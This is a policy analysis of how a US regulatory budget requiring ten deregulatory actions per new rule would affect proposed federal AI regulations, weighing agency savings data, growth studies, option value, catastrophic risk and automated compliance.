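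Agencies can get credit for withdrawing AI rules that never took effect. In 2023 the SEC proposed to make brokers and investment advisers deal with conflicts of interest when using predictive data analytics, a category that would have included many AI tools. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Under Clark's guidance, a significant proposal from before January 20, 2025 may count as a repeal if the agency formally withdraws it and removes it from the Unified Agenda. As under the 2017 order, the withdrawal earns no savings, but the SEC could count it as one of the ten actions it would need for a new AI rule.

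The 2026 regulatory plan includes a Commerce Department framework for safely spreading American AI technology abroad, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. The department could probably claim the foreign affairs exemption, because the bureau in charge runs export controls. Clark did not attach the two-part test to that exemption. Commerce already uses exemptions more than any other agency, with 93 exempt entries in the 2026 agenda. The American Action Forum found the grounds for some of them "murky" and suspected labeling mistakes.

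### Which agencies could afford an AI rule

The official accounts for fiscal 2025 show large but very uneven savings. OIRA reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, and net savings with a present value of $211.8bn. The table gives the figures for seven agencies that might regulate AI and shows whether each could have covered the hypothetical rule from that year's credits alone, assuming OMB let it carry over everything it earned.

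| Agency | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Net savings | Could it cover a $571m rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 32 | 0 | $47.7bn | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | 40 | 2 | $19.3bn | Yes |
| SEC | 23 | 0 | $4.2bn | Yes |
| Federal Communications Commission | 10 | 1 | $418m | No, short on both |
| Transportation | 78 | 0 | $23m | No, short on savings |
| Commerce | 9 | 0 | $0 | No, short on both |
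| FTC | 0 | 0 | $0 | No, short on both |

Homeland Security had enough savings for more than 80 such rules but enough deregulatory actions for only three. Transportation was short of savings rather than actions. The FTC has since completed two deregulatory actions, including the withdrawal of its ban on non-compete clauses, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). It would still need eight more, or a transfer. Congress's or the White House's choice of agency to regulate AI could therefore matter as much as the rule's cost.

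Much of the credit came from rules that no longer mattered. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, reports that 428 of the 646 actions changed guidance, policy letters and internal documents, not the Code of Federal Regulations. Counting only the other 218 gives a ratio of about 43 to 1, and most of those 218 actions removed obsolete text.

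The Treasury claimed $128.6bn of the savings, about 61 percent, from 118 actions, none of which was a rulemaking. Most were tax notices and declarations that old rulings no longer applied, and many of these concerned laws that Congress had repealed years earlier. The center also questions two Homeland Security actions that rescinded a chemical security program and its online portal. The program's legal authority had lapsed in 2023, so it is hard to see what companies were still spending on it. If OIRA keeps accepting such credits, Homeland Security could offset an AI rule without reducing anyone's costs. The center could not check the figures further because OIRA had not published a worksheet for each action.

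Legal Theory Blog's *McLaughlin & Rozinsky on When Regulatory Metrics Disagree* (2026) summarizes an audit in which Patrick McLaughlin and Dariel Rozinsky compared the official ratio of 129 to 1 with other measures. They classified the final rules from the administration's first 365 days and found 481 that reduced burdens and 671 that increased them. These counts are consistent with the official ratio because OIRA counts guidance among the removals and leaves minor rules out of the additions. They also show how many rules agencies could issue without needing an offset. Over the same year, the number of restrictive terms in the federal code, such as "shall" and "must", fell by 0.56 percent.

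There is better evidence that agencies wrote fewer expensive rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, against 70 in Biden's first year and 54 in Obama's. But agencies issued only 23 in the first year of Trump's earlier term, when the ratio was two for one.

### The fiscal 2026 budget

In *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, OIRA promised to release the agencies' allowances for fiscal 2026 "in the future". Without knowing an agency's allowance, an outsider can calculate the $571m but not how much of it the agency would have to save.

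From October 2025 to July 2, 2026, the American Action Forum counted 70 deregulatory rules and 11 regulatory ones, with net savings of about $1.1trn. Nearly all of the savings came from a single action, in which the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and the vehicle emission limits that depended on it. Without that repeal, the savings come to about $18bn. The ratio of deregulatory to regulatory rules is below the ten-for-one target, but the forum counts only published rules with measurable economic effects, so agencies may have made up the difference with guidance and minor actions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which supports the policy, found 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory actions among recently completed rules with effects of $100m or more a year. It concluded that the administration had yet to demonstrate the full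 ten-for-one accounting.

The greenhouse gas repeal, at an estimated $1.09trn, could cover the cost of about 1,900 incident-reporting rules, but it would count as only one of the ten actions needed for a single such rule. Its value is also disputed. The EPA put its total deregulatory savings at more than $1.6trn in October, according to WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026), and the law professor Dan Farber called the agency's claims "a house of cards". Farber thinks they owe more to spin than to economics (*Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, 2026).

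The budget has not kept the administration from issuing costly rules that it wants. When the EPA issued a renewable fuel rule, it became the most expensive regulatory action under the order up to that time, according to the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026). The year's four regulatory rules then had a combined cost of about $41.6bn, roughly 70 times the cost of the hypothetical AI rule. More are on the way. Of the 173 major rules that agencies are actively working on, 45 are labeled "regulatory" and 74 "deregulatory", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026).

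## Should new AI rules have to fit a regulatory budget?

The groups most likely to argue for putting AI rules under a regulatory budget have asked for other things, so the case has to be pieced together. The free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University has published much of the research in favor of such budgets. In *Incorporating Prospective and Retrospective Review into a Regulatory Budget*, McLaughlin and Michel (2018) argued that rules affect the economy much as taxes and spending do, so Congress should score and track them too. Mercatus's *Regulation* page features a commentary called "Federal Regulatory Budgeting Would Boost Economic Growth".

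No Mercatus text seems to apply a regulatory budget to AI rules by name. In September 2025 the White House asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back. Mercatus's Stratmann (2025) replied in *Request for Information—Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* with proposals to help tribal governments adopt AI. The case for an AI budget therefore extends Mercatus's general argument.

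James Broughel was at Mercatus when he compared federal and state budgets, but he had moved to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) by 2023, when he set out his views on AI. In *Rules for Robots*, he asks regulators to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, and list and rank alternatives. He recommends ranking them by cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis or risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a rule removes with those it creates. He warns that rules pile up when agencies add new ones without repealing old ones, but he doesn't ask for a regulatory budget. *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's response to the White House, doesn't ask for one either. It calls for Congress to override state AI laws and for clearer antitrust guidance.

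An advocate of a regulatory budget for AI would need three premises: that accumulated rules slow growth, that early AI rules are likely to be mistaken and hard to reverse, and that a cap would make agencies remove rules written before AI.

### Do accumulated rules slow growth?

Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto tried to measure the damage from accumulated regulation in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, a 2016 Mercatus working paper that Crews (2026) still cites in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*. They used RegData, a project McLaughlin started that uses software to count binding words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimate which industries each passage affects. They matched these counts to economic data for 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 and fitted a growth model in which firms become more productive by investing in better products and methods,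 and rules can distort that investment.

They then ran the model with regulation frozen at its 1980 level. The simulated economy grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than the real one and was nearly 25 percent larger by 2012, a gap of $4 trillion, or about $13,000 per person. Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee made a similar case in 2024, citing more than 1.3 million federal restrictions in 2021 and a lack of review after agencies issue them.

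The $4trn estimate depends heavily on the model, since nobody can observe what would have happened if America had stopped adding rules in 1980. It also depends on counting restrictive words such as "must". In *Capturing the Administrative State, Word by Word*, McLaughlin (2026) concedes that "Not every 'must' carries the same cost", though he considers restrictions a better measure than pages. GDP also leaves out much of what rules are meant to achieve. If a rule prevents an early death, most of the value to the person who lives longer isn't counted in an industry's output.

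Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, who holds a chair at Mercatus, used the same data to test whether federal regulation explained the long decline in American start-ups. In 2018 they reported little or no effect. Their finding makes the largest estimates harder to accept, but it doesn't refute the growth study, because rules could slow investment at existing firms without deterring new ones.

Even if the estimate is right, it is an average over decades of rules on everything from banking to meat, so an agency can't use it to judge whether a particular AI rule is worth its cost. And if binding words slow growth, the present US order has done little to address the problem, since the number of those words fell by less than 1 percent in the administration's first year.

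### Is it better to wait?

The second premise has more to do with AI itself. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* argue that nobody yet knows what AI will be used for, so early rules will ban some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. In the meantime, existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products still apply. The center bases its advice on "option value", the idea from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that keeping a choice open has value when a decision is hard to undo and better information is coming.

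For example, suppose an AI product has a 40 percent chance of causing $300m of harm, which a rule would prevent, and a 60 percent chance of causing none. The rule costs $100m, and nobody can recover the money. Issuing it now is worth 0.4 × 300 − 100 = $20m on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the product is harmful, the agency could issue the rule only if it was needed. Waiting would then be worth 0.4 × (300 − 100) = $80m on average, $60m more than issuing the rule now.

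This assumes that no harm occurs during the year. If a harmful product does $*h*m of its damage before the rule takes effect, waiting is worth $(80 − 0.4*h*)m, and the agency should act now if *h* is more than 150. The gain from waiting also depends on the rule being hard to reverse. If repealing a needless rule after a year would recover $90m of the $100m, acting now would be worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 10 = $74m, and waiting would be better only if *h* was below 15. The International Center for Law & Economics sensibly recommends that AI rules expire or face periodic review, but this weakens its own argument for waiting because it makes rules easier to reverse.

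Repealing a law can't undo all of its effects. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier worried that a well-meant law could push AI development onto a worse path that would be hard to leave. Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, worried instead that if lawmakers wait, they may not get another chance to act, or may get one only after a catastrophe. He noted that the default outcome in legislation is that nothing happens.

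The center's best precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for space tourism for eight years unless a serious incident occurred, and it later extended the ban to 2023. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent, and the industry grew. But the government kept licensing launches and enforcing safety standards to protect everyone else, and the passengers who went without detailed protection had chosen to fly. Someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack hasn't agreed to that risk, so the spaceflight law better supports leaving willing users alone than delaying rules that protect bystanders.

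Some opponents of early rules also appeal to the race with China. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that the growing number of state AI bills makes American developers compete "with one arm tied behind their backs". But the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a country that gives up regulation to win the race doesn't gain a secure lead, because its rivals acquire the same dangerous capabilities. He is criticizing deregulation in general, so his argument counts against a regulatory budget for AI only where its supporters rely on the race.

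The value of waiting may not support a budget. The case for waiting gets weaker as evidence comes in, but a cap applies regardless of the evidence. An agency would need the same savings for a rule based on five years of recorded failures as for one based on a guess.

### Clearing out rules written before AI

Many old rules make little sense for AI. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that pilots need a medical certificate, which an autonomous aircraft can't obtain, and that car brakes must work by foot. A carmaker can ask for an exemption, but it may wait a long time. General Motors applied for one for a self-driving car in January 2018. Regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment and still hadn't decided when the company withdrew its application in 2020. An agency that needed savings to offset the cost of a new AI rule would have a reason to fix these old ones.

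Some rules that obstruct AI also protect people. A lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, which is difficult if a neural network made the decision. The center wants the law to accept explanations that meet set testing and documentation standards, even if nobody can fully interpret the model. Lenders might then choose borrowers more accurately, but a rejected applicant could find it harder to spot a mistake and challenge it.

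EPIC, a privacy research group in Washington, told the White House in October 2025 that it rejected the idea that existing laws are a hindrance. It argued that if lawmakers wrote those laws without AI in mind, that was a reason for more protection. It added that removing safeguards would punish firms that had spent money to comply and reward those that had cut corners. EPIC was answering a general request for rules to cut, and it didn't discuss regulatory budgets in its comments.

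Another problem with a budget is that the savings can come from rules unrelated to AI. A transport department could offset the cost of a rule on self-driving software by letting truck drivers work longer hours. The new rule might save some lives, but it wouldn't help the people killed by tired truck drivers.

Supporters reply that this doesn't happen much in practice. The R Street Institute's *Good Ideas that Might Find Favor In a New Era* (2021) says it is "fairly clear" from Britain, Canada and several American states that budgets cut costs "without sacrificing the benefits". The British record doesn't support that confidence, because departments and auditors left hardly any evidence about benefits. McLaughlin favors budgets and offsets as real constraints but says they are "not magic", and he admits that for most regulations "we simply don't know if they are working". That is a good reason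 to review old rules, but also to be nervous about a system that rewards agencies for repealing them before anyone has checked whether they work.

The government could get most of the benefit described in the third premise without a cap. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes an audit in which agencies list the rules that assume a human operator or a fixed product, then replace them with performance standards. An audit would target the rules that obstruct AI, whereas a budget lets an agency fill its quota with whatever is easiest to remove, which in fiscal 2025 was often obsolete guidance.

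### Rare catastrophes

The hardest AI rules to fit into any accounting system are those meant to prevent disasters that may never happen. Suppose a rule costs $200m a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1trn catastrophe. If that chance was 1 in 1,000, the rule prevents $500m of expected harm a year and easily passes cost-benefit analysis. If it was 1 in 10,000, the rule prevents $50m and fails badly. Ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't settle which estimate is right, because that outcome is at least 99 percent likely in both cases.

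Under the 2025 order, the agency would need savings with a present value of about $2.9bn either way. Benefits don't count toward the budget, so the constraint isn't specific to catastrophic risk. But it does the most damage when a rule's benefits are very large compared with its cost. A rule that really did avert a $1trn disaster would be an extreme case.

A supporter could answer that this is why a cap is useful. Broughel warns about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone argues that any cost is justified if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction. He thinks cost-benefit analysis can mislead in such cases. A cap would limit the costs an agency could impose to address phantom risks.

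A regulatory budget would also limit spending on real dangers. Broughel's own remedy is to demand evidence that the danger exists and that the rule would work, and he suggests comparing the costs of different ways to avert the same disaster. He accepts strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. He generally prefers resilience, by which he means relying on markets and wealth to cope with harm. In his comparison of eight scenarios, resilience is clearly better in four and prevention in none, so he makes resilience the default. But counting scenarios gives one where AI is harmless as much weight as one where it could destroy civilization.

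In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Elizabeth Skerry (2026) of Public Citizen, the group that sued over the 2017 order, opposes letting agencies use AI to write rules. Part of her reason is the valuation problem, since someone has to judge the worth of benefits that nobody can quantify, such as clean air. She also says that agencies already know which rules are needed, and that their biggest difficulty is corporate and political opposition to finishing them. She isn't writing about budgets, but if she is right, a budget would give those opponents another way to stop a rule.

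### A regulator with nothing to trade

A new AI regulator would start with no rules to repeal, so for its first costly rule it would have to get all ten deregulatory actions from another agency or ask for an exemption.

Broughel borrows a distinction between technologies that are "born captive", because they arrive in a field the government already regulates, and those that are "born free". Self-driving cars and diagnostic software are born captive, and the agencies that regulate them have decades of old rules they can repeal to offset new ones. General-purpose AI models are much closer to born free. So a budget makes it hardest to add AI rules where few rules exist, although the gaps in protection may well be larger there.

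The government could soften the constraint on a new regulator by giving it a positive cost allowance to start with. That would cover the cost of its first rules, but the regulator would still have to find ten rules to repeal for each new one. Congress could also put the regulator inside a department with plenty of credits, such as Homeland Security, but then the choice of who regulates AI would depend partly on which departments happened to have credits.

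Some supporters of a budget would welcome the obstacle. Broughel thinks that a commission set up to regulate AI would look for ways to justify its own existence, and that new AI agencies would favor the largest firms. Congress can weigh these arguments against a new regulator when it decides whether to create one, but they are less convincing as reasons to create one and then leave it unable to issue rules.

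### The costs a budget may miss

Opponents of AI rules worry most that the rules will keep useful products from being built. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes this opportunity cost from the cost of compliance. Compliance costs are relatively easy to see. For example, quality requirements in nuclear plants have added an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel. The opportunity cost is what a firm would have earned by putting the resources it spends on compliance to their best alternative use, plus what consumers lose when a product comes late or never. It is harder to observe, and it may become much larger over time because growth compounds.

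The US order counts such losses when an agency lifts a restriction on something people already understand, such as a car without manual controls. But an agency has no comparable way to estimate the value of an AI product that nobody has thought of yet.

Agencies might then shift to rules whose costs nobody records, as DeMuth warned. For example, a rule could make developers wait six months before they release a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) to the public. This involves almost no paperwork, so an agency might score it at $2m a year even if the delay costs the economy far more. An agency short of allowance would be tempted to choose it over the $40m incident-reporting rule, even though it is the kind of rule the budget's supporters most dislike.

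Much of the feared cost also comes from state and local laws, which a federal regulatory budget doesn't cover. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) urges states and cities to show restraint, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks that overriding state AI laws is probably the best single thing Congress could do for AI. A federal rule that replaced fifty state rules might save companies a lot of money. But as with the labels on bioengineered food, it could still use up an agency's allowance if officials counted those savings as a benefit rather than as a reduction in the rule's cost.

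The International Center for Law & Economics would account for innovation in cost-benefit analysis by requiring agencies to assess how an AI rule would affect new entrants, competition and America's position abroad. These estimates would be rough, but officials can discuss rough estimates alongside the others in a cost-benefit analysis. Under a regulatory budget, they would have to either turn each estimate into a charge against the budget or leave it out.

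### When AI does the paperwork

AI may also make AI rules cheaper to comply with. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about regulating AI, both expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as testing models, compiling reports and telling regulators about incidents. This would help small firms most, because they can't spread the cost of a legal department over billions of dollars in sales.

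Automating compliance would also change the cost charged to the agency's budget. In the podcast, O'Keefe used made-up figures of $1m for evaluating one AI model today and $10,000 once AI does most of the work. Suppose a rule requires 40 evaluations a year. At $1m each, they cost $40m a year, and the agency needs savings of $571m under the 2025 order, the same as for the incident-reporting rule. At $10,000 each, it needs $5.7m. If the agency expects the cost to start at $40m and halve every year, the present value is 40/(0.07 + 0.5), or about $70m. The charge therefore depends mostly on a forecast of AI progress, and an agency that wants the rule has an incentive to predict that costs will fall quickly. However cheap compliance becomes, the agency still needs ten deregulatory actions unless OIRA exempts the rule.

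Some costs won't fall this way. If a rule requires humans to try to make a model misbehave, a company has to hire humans, and AI can't shorten a six-month wait. In a discussion with colleagues, Alan Rozenshtein also suggested that the largest firms may care little about paperwork and object to what the rules make them do. O'Keefe thought cheap compliance would at least let people argue directly about those requirements.

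O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which Congress would pass an AI rule now but have it take effect only when the cost of compliance falls below a set figure. The commerce secretary, for instance, might decide when that has happened. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* also argues against starting too early because a premature rule could delay the AI systems that would make compliance cheap.

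A trigger still delays the rule, possibly for a long time. Frazier suggested a backstop date, so the rule would take effect after perhaps 18 months or three years even if the cost hadn't fallen. O'Keefe conceded that a trigger suits only problems where the cheap tools are likely to arrive before the catastrophe. But a trigger limits the cost of the AI rule itself, and doesn't require anyone to give up an unrelated protection. A regulatory budget would let the agency impose the $1m evaluations today, as long as it had repealed enough other regulation.
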